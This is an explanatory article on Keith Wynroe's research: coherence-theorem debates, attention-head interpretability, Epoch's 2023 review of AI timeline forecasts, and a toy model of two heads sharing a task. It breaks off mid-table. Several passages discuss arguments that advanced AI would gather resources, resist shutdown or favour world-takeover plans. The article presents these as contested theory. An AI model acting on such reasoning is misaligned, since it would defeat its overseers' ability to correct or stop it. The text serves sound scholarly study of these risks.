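# Keith Wynroe's work on AI timelines forecasts and on attention heads in language models

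## Keith Wynroe's career and public arguments, and how attention heads work

Keith Wynroe is an AI researcher who has published on forecasting and mechanistic interpretability. The forecasting work concerns when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI whose effect on the economy and society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what computation a neural network performs by studying its internal numbers. Wynroe's work in that field concerns attention heads, the components of a language model that carry information from one word of a text to another. Wynroe has also argued in online forums about whether mathematical results on rational choice support the fear that advanced AI will be dangerous.

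Wynroe's research record starts on 17 January 2023, when Epoch, a group that studies trends in AI, published *Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence timelines* (Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla, 2023). The survey compared models and expert judgements of when transformative AI will come. Ten days later the three posted it on LessWrong, a discussion forum much used by AI safety researchers, as *Literature review of TAI timelines*, with Wynroe under the handle keith_wynroe. Beyond authorship of the survey, Wynroe's exact position at Epoch is not on the public record.

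Later in 2023 Wynroe moved to interpretability through MATS, a mentorship programme for new AI safety researchers, then called SERI MATS, in which each "stream" works under one mentor. During the training phase of Neel Nanda's stream, Wynroe and Lauren Greenspan built the very small network they describe in *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*. Wynroe then joined Lee Sharkey's stream for the winter of 2023–24, in a cohort of 63 fellows and 20 mentors, according to MATS. That stream produced a method, posted in July 2024, for finding which features of a text make a head attend where it does. Wynroe's public research record ends there, though there are slightly later forum comments replying to a post of 2 August 2024.

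### Coherence theorems and incomplete preferences

LessWrong collects those comments and the replies to them under the title *All of keith_wynroe's Comments + Replies*. Their most frequent subject is the coherence argument, which requires some decision theory to state.

An agent maximises expected utility if one can attach a number to every outcome such that the agent always picks the option with the highest probability-weighted sum of those numbers. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that such numbers exist exactly when the agent's preferences over lotteries (options that yield outcomes with given probabilities) obey four axioms:

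- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent holds at least one to be at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: an agent that prefers X to Y also prefers a mixture of X with some Z to the same mixture of Y with Z.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers some mixture of X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other mixture of X and Z.

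Many writers on AI risk also argue that agents with incoherent preferences can be exploited. For example, an agent might pay $1 to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, $1 to swap strawberry for chocolate, and $1 to swap chocolate for vanilla. After three trades it has the vanilla it began with and is $3 poorer. Philosophers call this a money pump. The coherence argument generalises from such cases. It holds that any agent that cannot be described as maximising expected utility will, in some situation, end up worse off by its own standards. It then claims that a sufficiently advanced AI will not let that happen, and so will behave as an expected utility maximiser. This easily extends to the claim that such an AI will gather resources and resist shutdown. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defended a version of this argument against earlier critics.

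In February 2023 Elliott Thornley, who posts as EJT, attacked the opening premise in *There are no coherence theorems*. He found that none of the theorems proponents cite shows that an agent who fails to maximise expected utility can be exploited. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result does not concern exploitation. The complete class theorem does concern strategies that are worse than some alternative, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum replied with a small theorem: if an agent has a price for switching between any two possible worlds, and no cycle of switches loses it money, then its preferences are transitive. The proof works, but it assumes completeness by giving the agent a price for every pair.

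Completeness is the weak point because an agent can fail to rank two things without being indifferent between them. Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Adding a dollar to the egg would lead someone indifferent between the two to choose the egg, but someone who cannot compare them may still have no preference. If A is the egg, A+ is the egg with a dollar, and B is the album, the agent prefers A+ to A but ranks neither against B.

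Suppose the agent holds A+ (an egg and a dollar) and a trader offers B (an album) for it. The agent's preferences allow the swap, so it accepts. The trader then offers A (just the egg) for B, and the agent's preferences allow that swap too. If the agent accepts both trades, it ends up with the egg and the trader has the dollar. The agent can avoid this by following a rule never to take an option worse than one it has already turned down. It turned down A+ when it accepted B, and A is worse than A+, so it refuses the second trade and keeps the album. It has lost nothing by its own standards, since it does not rank B below A+. Following the rule also didn't go against its preferences, since it never preferred A to B.

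Thornley proves that this holds generally for an agent that has transitive strict preferences, knows which trades are coming, and looks ahead. If the rule excluded Y because Y is worse than some earlier option X, and left only Z, which the agent likes less than Y, then by transitivity Z would also be worse than X. Every option at that stage would be worse than X, so an agent that looks ahead would have taken X and never reached that stage. One commenter pointed out that a gamble may turn out badly, and the rule could then stop the agent from accepting an option better than what it now has. Thornley conceded this and restricted the rule to cases where no uncertainty has resolved in the meantime.

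Johan Gustafsson, whose 2022 book gives money-pump arguments for each of the four axioms, raised a deeper objection in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *There are no coherence theorems*. He argued that the agent has no reason to follow the rule at the second trade, because A+ is gone and A is not worse than anything still available. This has some force as a point about what rationality requires. Thornley answered that the coherence argument is a prediction about what advanced AI systems will do, and that the prediction is undermined if a system might well follow the rule.

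Wynroe took Thornley's side in the LessWrong thread. A critic had said that nobody in the field believed in perfect coherence anyway, since a powerful AI could easily be irrational about one tiny matter that never comes up. Wynroe replied that the critic had missed the new claim, which is that an agent with incomplete preferences and a suitable rule is not exploitable even in principle, and so has nothing to repair. An AI with one irrational quirk could still lose money to an opponent strong enough to steer it into a situation where the quirk matters, so one may still expect a clever AI to hide or repair the quirk. Wynroe also asked whether humans have complete preferences, and why anyone should expect them when so few of the possible orderings are complete.

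The usual reply is that some utility function fits any behaviour. Even the ice-cream trader counts as a maximiser if its utilities are defined over entire histories of the world and the history in which it pays $3 for nothing ranks highest. A commenter made this argument on the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2023, in response to *Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong*, an essay criticising one of the best-known proponents of the view that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. The commenter argued that decision theory treats agents as black boxes and considers only whether their behaviour fits the formula.

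Wynroe answered that slicing outcomes finely enough to make any behaviour coherent "removes basically all of the predictive content" of the theorems. The argument for AI risk needs an AI that notices it is exploitable and makes its preferences consistent in response. If the AI is not exploitable by its own standards, an outsider's redescription of its behaviour gives it no motive to change. The commenter had also suggested that a system that needs an absurdly long utility function is probably better not modelled as an agent. Wynroe said in the same answer that this gets the lesson backwards. If describing someone's choices takes a function that mentions the day of the week and the price of blueberries, then expected utility is a poor model of that person, who is still an agent. This reply seems right against the objection as stated, since a formula that fits every possible behaviour rules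 none out.

The best reply from the other side came a year later and no longer allowed just any utility function. John Wentworth and David Lorell's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) uses a deterministic decision process, in which the current state and the agent's action fix the next state. Only the state at some final time has value, so nobody can explain a wasteful path by saying the agent prefers that path. When Wynroe complained in the comments that people still draw more from such theorems than they contain, Wentworth answered that a utility function fitted to an arbitrary system usually concerns the near future and things close to the system. But a system that makes and executes long-term plans has to behave, at least approximately, as though it were maximising a function of things far away in space and time.

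Wynroe replied that having preferences about future states does not amount to maximising any particular resource in them, and that there is still freedom in how one describes the world. For any system, Wynroe argued, one can find a coding scheme that gives the shortest descriptions to the states the system happens to bring about, and then call those states its target. Another commenter, dxu, denied that this freedom is real. dxu argued that description lengths under any two coding schemes differ by at most the length of a program that translates between them, and that a scheme giving an arbitrary rule of conduct a short description as a goal would be too complex for any physical system to use. Wynroe thought such a bound still left room for wildly different priors.

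dxu is probably right about gerrymandered descriptions. But the exchange doesn't undermine Thornley's position on completeness, because a system can steer the distant future and still have outcomes it does not rank against each other. Wynroe has said that an AI need not maximise expected utility to be frightening, since one with incomplete preferences could still firmly prefer an outcome that people dread. Without the theorem, though, we can't be sure in advance that an AI will push hard in some direction.

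### Lethal plans and functional decision theory

Wynroe made a similar complaint in his reply to a post about randomly chosen plans. The post's claim was roughly that a plan picked at random from all those that would achieve something enormously ambitious, such as emulating a human brain in software, would almost certainly be lethal, even if simpler plans were more likely to be picked, because seizing resources and power helps with nearly any goal. Wynroe did not see why lethal plans should dominate if the only condition is success. Plans to take over the world may succeed more reliably and so have more working variations, but a fully worked-out takeover may also be much more complex than a modest plan, which would make it less likely to be picked. Takeover plans would be favoured if the AI were maximising its probability of success. If it instead searches only until it finds a plan that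 seems good enough, its choice depends on the biases its training gave it, which is an empirical question.

In a much shorter remark, Wynroe described functional decision theory as more confused than wrong, because its defenders didn't realize they were talking past its rivals. Under the theory, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed, an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including inside other people's predictions of it. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz is harsher in *On Functional Decision Theory*, where he describes a case in which paying a blackmailer $1 would keep something ruinous secret. Under functional decision theory, the victim should not pay, because people known never to pay don't attract blackmailers. Schwarz calls this advice insane. The case also makes Wynroe's milder reading plausible, because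 a causal decision theorist asks what to do now that the blackmail letter has arrived, while a functional decision theorist reasons about which kind of person is better off.

### How an attention head works

Wynroe's interpretability research concerns attention heads, which are components of transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it keeps a vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. Most parts of the network work on one position at a time, but attention heads bring information from earlier positions to the current one.

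Let x_i be the residual stream at position i, written as a row of numbers. A head has four learned matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O, and performs the following steps, where d is the length of its query and key vectors:

```
query     q_i  = x_i W_Q
key       k_j  = x_j W_K
value     v_j  = x_j W_V
score     s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d
pattern   a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im)
output    o_i  = (Σ_j a_ij v_j) W_O
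```

The head computes the query at the token it attends from and a key at every token it may attend to. In a language model, these are the current token and those before it. The dot product of query and key is large when the two vectors point the same way. The fifth line is the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head uses these weights to average the value vectors, and the model adds the result to the residual stream at position i.

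Suppose a head attends over three tokens with scores of 8, 2 and −5. The exponentials are about 2,981, 7.39 and 0.0067, which sum to about 2,988. Dividing each by that sum gives weights of about 0.9975, 0.0025 and 0.000002, so the output is almost exactly the first token's value. Only the differences between scores affect the weights. Adding 10 to all three scores would leave the weights unchanged, and a token that scores 6 points higher than another always gets about 400 times its weight.

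The effect of changing a score depends heavily on which score it is. Raising the third from −5 to −1 increases its weight about 55-fold, but only to 0.0001. Lowering the first from 8 to 3 changes the weights to roughly 0.73, 0.27 and 0.0002, so the second token supplies over a quarter of the head's output. Anyone who tries to explain a head by approximating its scores therefore has to consider which scores the errors affect, because errors of similar size can have negligible or severe effects.

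The four matrices work in pairs. A head uses its queries and keys only in their dot product, so the score depends on W_Q and W_K through one combined matrix, W_Q multiplied by the transpose of W_K. Researchers call this part of the head the QK circuit, and it determines where the head attends. W_V and W_O likewise combine into the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes, given the token it attends to. A head can use only a small part of the space these combined matrices act on. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model that interpretability researchers often study, the residual stream has 768 dimensions, but each head's queries and keys have 64.

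Because the score is a product of two sides, a property of the current token raises it only in combination with a property of an earlier token. The OV circuit has no access to this pairing. From this, Wynroe argued in a comment on other researchers' work that although a QK circuit can store a surprisingly large number of token pairs, if one key property matches many query properties, the head copies the same information whichever of them triggered it. The OV circuit, rather than interference among the stored pairs, might therefore limit how many pairs are useful.

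Induction heads are the standard example of how the two circuits work. If a text contains "Marie Curie" and later "Marie" again, an induction head attends from the second "Marie" to the earlier "Curie", and its OV circuit makes "Curie" more likely as the next word. A study in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the online journal of Anthropic's interpretability team, identified such heads by averaging each head's attention over these pairs of positions. Induction heads in early layers often copied literally, while those in middle layers matched more loosely.

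### Superposition, sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Connor Kissane, Robert Krzyzanowski and colleagues examined every attention head in GPT-2 Small and estimated that at least 90% have several unrelated roles. They reported this in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, which MATS lists among its fellows' papers.

One explanation is superposition. Interpretability researchers usually take a feature, meaning one property of the input such as "this text is French", to be a direction in the space of a model's activations. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but a network can represent more features if their directions overlap somewhat. Whether this helps depends on how rarely the features occur, as *Toy Models of Superposition*, a student poster from Cambridge, shows in small networks. When features are active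 most of the time, a network stores only the most important ones. As features become active less often, it starts to store others too, at first in opposite pairs along a single dimension.

In an opposite pair, one feature pushes a number up and the other pushes it down. A unit that ignores negative values can read the first feature, and a unit with the sign reversed can read the second. The scheme fails only when both features are active and partly cancel. If each is active 1% of the time, independently of the other, that happens once in 10,000 inputs, so the number can represent a second feature with few errors.

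Attention head superposition extends the idea from directions to heads: a model may spread more attention behaviours over its heads than it has heads. A researcher who inspects heads one by one would then find only parts of many behaviours. This is still a hypothesis about real models, though several groups take it seriously. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues report in *Progress on Attention* that Anthropic's team made it a research priority partly because of a toy model that exhibits it. He, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed a replacement for ordinary attention layers with thousands of heads, only a few of which are active at a time. They hoped each head would capture one interaction between features that the original model had spread across several heads.

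Sparse dictionary learning is the main method for extracting features from superposition. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, takes an activation vector x from the model and computes a much longer list of feature strengths, f = ReLU(xW + b), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. It then rebuilds x as a sum of learned directions, each multiplied by its strength. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the strengths, which drives most of them to zero. Researchers describe the result partly by its L0, the average number of features active on a token. A low L0 gives shorter explanations but usually worse reconstruction.

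A transcoder has the same structure as an SAE, but it takes one activation as input and predicts another, such as a layer's output from its input. Its features therefore have to be useful for the computation between the two. Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Neel Nanda trained transcoders on language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as SAEs. The target matters because an SAE that reconstructs activations well may have learned more about the structure of the data than about what the network does with it. Lee Sharkey, who later mentored Wynroe, made this criticism with Dan Braun and colleagues. They instead trained dictionaries to keep the model's final predictions the same when the reconstruction replaces the original activation.

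A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on an attention head's output can show what the head wrote at a given position, but not why it attended to one token rather than another. That depends on the attention scores, each of which is computed from features at two positions.

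## The 2023 Epoch review of forecasts of transformative AI

At Epoch AI, Wynroe co-wrote a survey of ten forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive. Published forecasts ranged from about 2040 to after the year 3000. The survey describes the method behind each forecast, restates the forecasts in a common form and includes ratings by Epoch staff of how much they trusted each one. The authors meant it as a starting point for readers and warned against treating the ratings as exact probabilities. They left out forecasts that came with little explanation, such as Daniel Kokotajlo's, and influential work that gave no explicit forecast. The numbers reflect opinion in late 2022 and early 2023.

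Five of the forecasts are model-based, meaning someone wrote down assumptions, estimated the parameters and calculated a range of dates. The other five are the overall judgments of individuals or groups, who may consider the models but need not follow any of them. Inside-view models work from details of the technology, such as how much computing power a system needs and what that power costs, while outside-view models leave out most of those details and rely on how often comparable things have happened before.

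### The ten forecasts

Biological anchors, an inside-view model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, uses benchmarks from nature to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative system. The benchmarks range from about 10^24 operations to about 10^52, and include the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime and the computation evolution performed to produce that brain. Cotra weighted the benchmarks and estimated when a developer could afford each amount, given trends in hardware prices, algorithmic efficiency and spending.

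Semi-informative priors, an outside-view model by Tom Davidson, treats AI research since about 1956 as a series of trials that have all failed so far. It starts from Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of success on the next trial at 1/(n + 2) after n failures. That rule implies a 50% chance of success on the first trial, so Davidson replaced it with a family of rules that give a lower initial chance. He also tested different definitions of a trial, such as a calendar year or a year of one researcher's work.

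The insight-based model assumes a distribution for how many major discoveries AI requires and extrapolates the past rate of discovery in a straight line. The whole brain emulation model estimates when computing power, funding, scanning and neuroscience will all be sufficient to simulate a human brain. The phase transitions model estimates when the economy will next shift to a much more productive way of working, based on how many times the economy doubled between past shifts.

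Among the judgments, AI Impacts' 2022 survey collected answers from 738 researchers who had published at two leading conferences, a response rate of 17%. The forecasting site Metaculus provided the combined prediction of 314 users in October 2022. Cotra and Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, each gave a personal view. The last judgment came from Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong records in forecasting contests. The team met on 21 January at Epoch's request (Samotsvety, 2023), and Epoch added the new figures to its published review. Eight members estimated when an AI would pass a Turing test in which the judges try hard to identify the AI, and the human competitor is in the top 5% for general knowledge and can consult experts. Their individual medians ranged from 2034 to 2060.

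These are Epoch AI's figures, with weights that add up to one within each group:

| Forecast | Kind | Chance by 2050 | Median year | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Model, inside view | 47% | 2052 | 0.50 |
| Semi-informative priors | Model, outside view | 11% | after 2100 | 0.28 |
| Phase transitions | Model, outside view | 8% | after 2100 | 0.16 |
| Insight-based model | Model, outside view | 8% | after 3000 | 0.03 |
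| Whole brain emulation | Model, inside view | 25% | 2064 | 0.03 |
| **Models combined** | | 27% | 2089 | |
| Samotsvety | Judgment | 60% | 2043 | 0.40 |
| Metaculus | Judgment | 63% | 2039 | 0.23 |
| Ajeya Cotra | Judgment | 60% | 2040 | 0.17 |
| Holden Karnofsky | Judgment | 44% | 2060 | 0.12 |
| AI Impacts survey | Judgment | 40% | 2059 | 0.08 |
| **Judgments combined** | | 57% | 2045 | |

The outside-view models give late dates because they assign substantial probability to transformative AI arriving centuries from now, which Epoch interpreted as futures where AI needs several unforeseen breakthroughs. The judgment-based forecasts are mostly earlier than even those of the inside-view models. Epoch could not tell whether these forecasters rejected the models or accepted them with different inputs, but thought that most were extrapolating from recent progress in machine learning.

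### How Epoch combined them

Eight members of staff divided their trust among the five models and, separately, among the five judgments. A model's weight stood for how likely its assumptions and method were to be essentially right, and a judgment's weight for how likely the forecaster was to be well calibrated. Epoch then averaged the eight sets of weights. (The eight weights printed for biological anchors average 0.52, not 0.50, but this changes the combined figure for 2050 by less than a point.)

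Not every source gave a probability for every year, so Epoch fitted a gamma distribution to the known points of each forecast. Gamma distributions are a family of curves for waiting times, with two adjustable parameters. With p_i for a forecast's probability of arrival by some year and w_i for its weight, Epoch combined the curves as follows:

```
models      P = Σ w_i p_i
judgments   o_i = p_i / (1 − p_i)
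            O   = Π o_i^(w_i)
            P   = O / (1 + O)
```

The formula for combining models is a linear average, which follows from assuming that exactly one of the models is true. It multiplies the chance that each model is right by the chance of transformative AI if that model is right, then adds the results to get the overall chance of transformative AI.

The formula for combining judgments is the geometric mean of odds. Each forecaster has already tried to weigh everything, so their judgments aren't mutually exclusive hypotheses, and the aim is to pool what they know. Forecasters often recommend this formula for doing so. One advantage is that if new evidence leads every forecaster to double their odds, the pooled odds double too, which is not generally true of a linear average.

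For 2050 the judgments of 40%, 63%, 60%, 60% and 44% (the survey, Metaculus, Samotsvety, Cotra and Karnofsky) correspond to odds of 0.67, 1.70, 1.50, 1.50 and 0.79. Raising each to the power of its weight and multiplying gives

```
0.67^0.08 × 1.70^0.23 × 1.50^0.40 × 1.50^0.17 × 0.79^0.12 ≈ 1.34
1.34 / 2.34 ≈ 57%
```

which is the published figure. The same exercise for the models, with the linear average, gives about 29% rather than the published 27%, because Epoch averaged the fitted curves and not the figures in the table. The gap is more noticeable for 2030. The five models give 8%, 6%, 4%, 3% and 1%, and no weighted average of those could reach the published 8% unless biological anchors had all the weight. At least one fitted curve must therefore start well above the forecast it represents.

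### How far the results depend on Epoch's choices

The combined figure for the models depends heavily on whose weights one uses. Respondent 3 gave biological anchors a weight of 0.83, which puts the chance of transformative AI by 2050 at about 41%. Respondent 5 gave them 0.14 and put most of the rest on outside-view models, which lowers the chance to about 16%. By 2100 the chances are about 69% and 33%, so the median falls within this century for Respondent 3 and after it for Respondent 5. Respondent 5 is also an exception to the authors' remark that team members either preferred inside-view models or weighted inside and outside views equally. The combined figure for the judgments varies much less, from 54% to 59% by 2050, depending on which respondent's weights are used.

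The Epoch review concluded that the results are sensitive to the weights "and even more so to choice of aggregation methodology". The table's figures show that this is wrong for 2050. Switching the models to the geometric mean of odds lowers the figure only from 29% to 24%, a fifth of the difference between Respondents 3 and 5. The median also barely moves, since both methods give about 51% by 2100.

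The conclusion does hold for the far tail. Suppose two equally weighted models give probabilities of 99.9% and 50% by some distant year. Their linear average is about 75%. Their odds are 999 and 1, and the geometric mean of those odds is about 32, or a probability of 97%. A forecast close to certainty therefore has much more influence under the geometric rule. Epoch's linear average does not reach 90% until the year 3022, because the outside-view models hold it down. The biological anchors curve approaches certainty long before that, so the geometric rule would probably bring the date forward by centuries, though this matters little for planning over the next few decades.

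Curve fitting caused a more practical problem. Karnofsky had written that there was "more than a 10% chance" of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Epoch at first fitted the 2036 figure as exactly 10%. After a reader pointed out that this would make the curve too low, Epoch dropped that figure and used only the other two. Two points determine a gamma curve, so there was no third point to check the fit against. A gamma curve that takes 40 years to climb from 50% to 67% has a long tail and also a steep start. The fitted curve implies a 10% chance by 2024 and 24% by 2030. Neither number strictly contradicts "more than 10%" by 2036, but it is hard to believe that Karnofsky meant them. Changing the 24% to 8%, for example, would lower the pooled judgment for 2030 from about 24% to 21%. Epoch did warn that the extrapolation would miss important parts of Karnofsky's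 view.

Epoch's version of Samotsvety's forecast also differs from the original, most of all in 2100. Samotsvety's pooled figures were 30% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 82% by 2100, while Epoch's were 28%, 60% and 89%. Two of the eight forecasters thought there was only an 80–90% chance that such an AI would ever arrive, mainly because some other catastrophe might come first. A gamma curve cannot represent that belief because it always rises to 100% eventually, which probably explains much of the gap in 2100.

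Epoch took its fitting procedure from AI Impacts' analysis of its own 2022 survey. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that both fitting a curve to each response and aggregating the curves require judgement calls. Choosing which survey question to use is also a judgement call. The survey's median of 2059 is for machines that outperform humans at every task, and AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* acknowledged that it left out the answers to a similar question about full automation of labour. Using the median for that question, 2164, would have made the survey one of the furthest-off forecasts in the table.

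### Overlap between the forecasts

The linear average makes sense only if the models are exclusive alternatives, and they are not. Whole brain emulation is the clearest exception, because it could produce transformative AI or fail to regardless of what happens in machine learning. If biological anchors' 47% and emulation's 25% described two independent routes, the chance that at least one succeeds by 2050 would be 1 − 0.53 × 0.75, or about 60%, whereas a linear average would fall between 25% and 47%. A reader made this objection when the survey came out, and an author replied that many of the other models, such as the outside-view ones, already implicitly cover emulation.

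That is a fair reply for the outside-view models, which count success by any route, but it doesn't justify assuming that exactly one model is right. Epoch AI suggested treating the emulation forecast as a latest date for transformative AI if other methods fail. It also pointed out that the routes aren't independent, since success in machine learning would remove much of the incentive to emulate brains. Emulation has a weight of 0.03, so it can't distort the total much.

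The relation between the two highest-weighted models is a bigger problem. Semi-informative priors deliberately leaves out the evidence about computing power that biological anchors uses. Both could be sound answers to different questions, one about what to believe when you know very little and the other about what to believe when you know more. If so, it is unclear what it means to give one a 28% chance of being right and the other 50%. The linear average is best understood as a compromise between ways of thinking, and the 2089 median shouldn't be read as anyone's considered forecast.

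One reader noted another overlap among the judgments, since Cotra and Karnofsky had influenced each other in conversation, and Metaculus and Samotsvety had already taken biological anchors into account. Cotra's personal forecast came from an updated version of that model, in which Cotra had also chosen the weights on the benchmarks. The reader suspected an echo chamber, so they gave the outside-view models more weight. Multiplying the odds together would make shared opinions look more certain than they are. Pooling avoids this, but it still carries any shared mistake into the combined forecast, so the closeness of the judgments is weak evidence that they are right. Another reader asked how much weight each of the two groups should get, given that their medians, 2089 and 2045, are 44 years apart. The overlap complicates this question because any average of the two would count biological anchors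 once as a model and again through the people it had influenced.

### Later forecasts from the same sources

Forecasts of advanced AI from most of these sources are now considerably earlier than they were in the 2023 table. Metaculus allows the most direct comparison because its question is the same. Its median was 2039 in October 2022, with a 29% chance by 2030. The median was April 2033 in a copy of the question page that Longterm Wiki saved on 26 February 2026, and later that year it was 8 November 2030, from about 1,900 forecasters.

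According to FutureSearch, the Metaculus community and several prominent forecasters moved their forecasts to later dates during 2025, but everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved to earlier dates.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that in AI Impacts' next survey, in 2023, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous survey. The median for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought* reports AI Impacts' survey of December 2024. Its respondents' forecasts were still far too late on at least one question. Their median date for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem of Millennium Prize standing was about 2054. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone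 underestimated it*, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Epoch's staff had given this survey the lowest weight of the five judgments, which so far looks like a good decision.

Samotsvety's median was 2043. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, one of the team's leaders, Eli Lifland, went on to work on the AI 2027 project, which gave roughly a 25% chance that superhuman coders would arrive in 2027. By November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They mean a system good enough that a company would rather dismiss its human researchers than do without it. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to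 automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their main reason was an estimate by METR, a group that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate.

These views come from one former contributor and new colleagues, and they concern milestones other than Samotsvety's Turing test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agreed with the direction of the update but put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. 80,000 Hours also cautions that Samotsvety's members had a prior interest in AI, which may make their forecasts earlier than those of equally skilled forecasters without it.

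Cotra's more recent forecasts concern nearer milestones, so they can't be compared directly with the 2040 median. For 2026, Cotra gave a 10% chance of nearly full automation of AI research and a 5% chance of AI that outperforms top human experts across the board. In a later update, which daily.dev's *Import AI 448* summarises, Cotra expected AI agents to complete tasks of about 100 hours by the end of the year. Other forecasts that extrapolate computing power, as biological anchors did, have also moved earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) places the central estimates of such models in the 2030s, compared with 2052 for Cotra's original.

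Epoch now publishes an index that combines AI performance on about 40 benchmarks. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin reports that progress on this index was roughly constant from 2022 to 2024 and has been two to three times faster since September 2024. Epoch also worked with two other groups on *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, which checks short-range predictions against results.

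Todd did a similar check over 18 months and found that nearly everyone had underestimated the pace of progress, superforecasters (people with the best records on geopolitical questions) most of all. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Todd notes that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment, so transformative AI in the survey's sense has not arrived and none of the ten forecasts has failed outright. Still, the evidence since 2023 favours the judgments and the inside-view models. Semi-informative priors can hardly take that evidence into account, because a year in which AI improves enormously without transforming the economy counts as one more failed trial.

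## The 2023 toy model of two attention heads sharing a task

In 2023 Lauren Greenspan and Keith Wynroe trained a one-layer network with two attention heads on a small puzzle. Neither head identified the answer alone, but their summed outputs did. Greenspan and Wynroe had first studied whether the heads that fill in names in a real language model share work, but they gave that up because the task, which seemed to involve just one feature, also involved others. They then built the toy model, in response to an earlier one from Anthropic, as an example of attention head superposition, in which a layer has more attention behaviours than heads.

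### Anthropic's skip-trigrams

A skip-trigram is a rule of the form "if A appeared earlier and the current token is B, predict D". In May 2023 Anthropic's interpretability team described small models trained on several such rules with the same first token, for example A … B → D and A … C → E. A head that follows both rules has to attend to A whether the current token is B or C, so its OV circuit writes the same output in both cases and can't favor D after B and E after C. Rules like these are called OV-incoherent. Using one head per rule would avoid the problem, but the models learned more rules than they had heads, and the team interpreted this as superposition.

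Two months later, Anthropic explained how a two-head version worked. One head writes the answer that would be right if A had appeared, and the other cancels it if A hasn't. Because the heads do different things, the team concluded that the model was building a complex feature out of simple ones.

Greenspan and Wynroe designed a task where the difficulty comes from the earlier tokens instead. The head always attends from the same token, but what it should copy from one earlier token depends on another that it isn't attending to. They called this case OV-coherent.

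### How the two heads find the answer

The inputs are the integers 0 to 11. Each sequence contains two signals from 1 to 4 and some noise tokens from 5 to 11. It ends in 0, where the network gives its answer. The order of the signals doesn't matter and a signal may appear twice, so there are ten possible answers. For the sequence 7, 4, 10, 3, 0 the answer is (3,4). The main version of the network has a head dimension of 5 and reaches perfect accuracy.

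Each head learned a strict ranking of the signals by attention score. From highest to lowest, the order is 2, 3, 4, 1 for head 0 and 1, 4, 3, 2 for head 1. Each head attends almost entirely to the highest-ranked signal present. If head 0 attends to 3, there can't be a 2 in the sequence, so its OV circuit can leave out (2,3) and raise only the other pairs that contain a 3.

With 3 and 4 present, head 0 attends to 3 and raises (1,3), (3,3) and (3,4). Head 1 attends to 4, which means there is no 1, and raises (2,4), (3,4) and (4,4). Only (3,4) gets a contribution from both. The idealised scheme looks like this:

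| Token attended to | Pairs head 0 raises | Pairs head 1 raises |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1,1) | (1,1), (1,2), (1,3), (1,4) |
| 2 | (1,2), (2,2), (2,3), (2,4) | (2,2) |
| 3 | (1,3), (3,3), (3,4) | (2,3), (3,3) |
| 4 | (1,4), (4,4) | (2,4), (3,4), (4,4) |

If 4 appears twice, both heads attend to it. The only pair both heads raise is (4,4). Head 0 also raises (1,4), and head 1 also raises (2,4) and (3,4).

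The scheme works for all ten pairs because the two heads rank the signals in exactly opposite orders. When the two signals in a pair differ, the heads attend to different ones, which identifies the pair. When a signal repeats, both heads attend to it. This rules out the signals that either head ranks higher, which are all the other signals. If both heads used the ranking 2, 3, 4, 1, both would attend to 3 for the pairs (3,4), (3,3) and (1,3), making those pairs indistinguishable.

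The trained weights are less tidy than the table. For instance, head 0 also slightly raises (3,3), (3,4) and (4,4) when it attends to a 1. With head dimensions below 3, some training runs produced a different solution, in which both heads attend to the same tokens in different proportions. Greenspan and Wynroe called this split attention and found it much harder to interpret. They were surprised that the network could still solve the task at a head dimension of 1, where each head reads a single number from each token.

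### Whether this is superposition

A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that a single head can do the whole task without any ranking. It attends evenly to all the signals, and its OV circuit uses a fixed matrix with a row for each signal and a column for each pair:

```
        11  12  13  14  22  23  24  33  34  44
  1      3   2   2   2   0   0   0   0   0   0
  2      0   2   0   0   3   2   2   0   0   0
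  3      0   0   2   0   0   2   0   3   2   0
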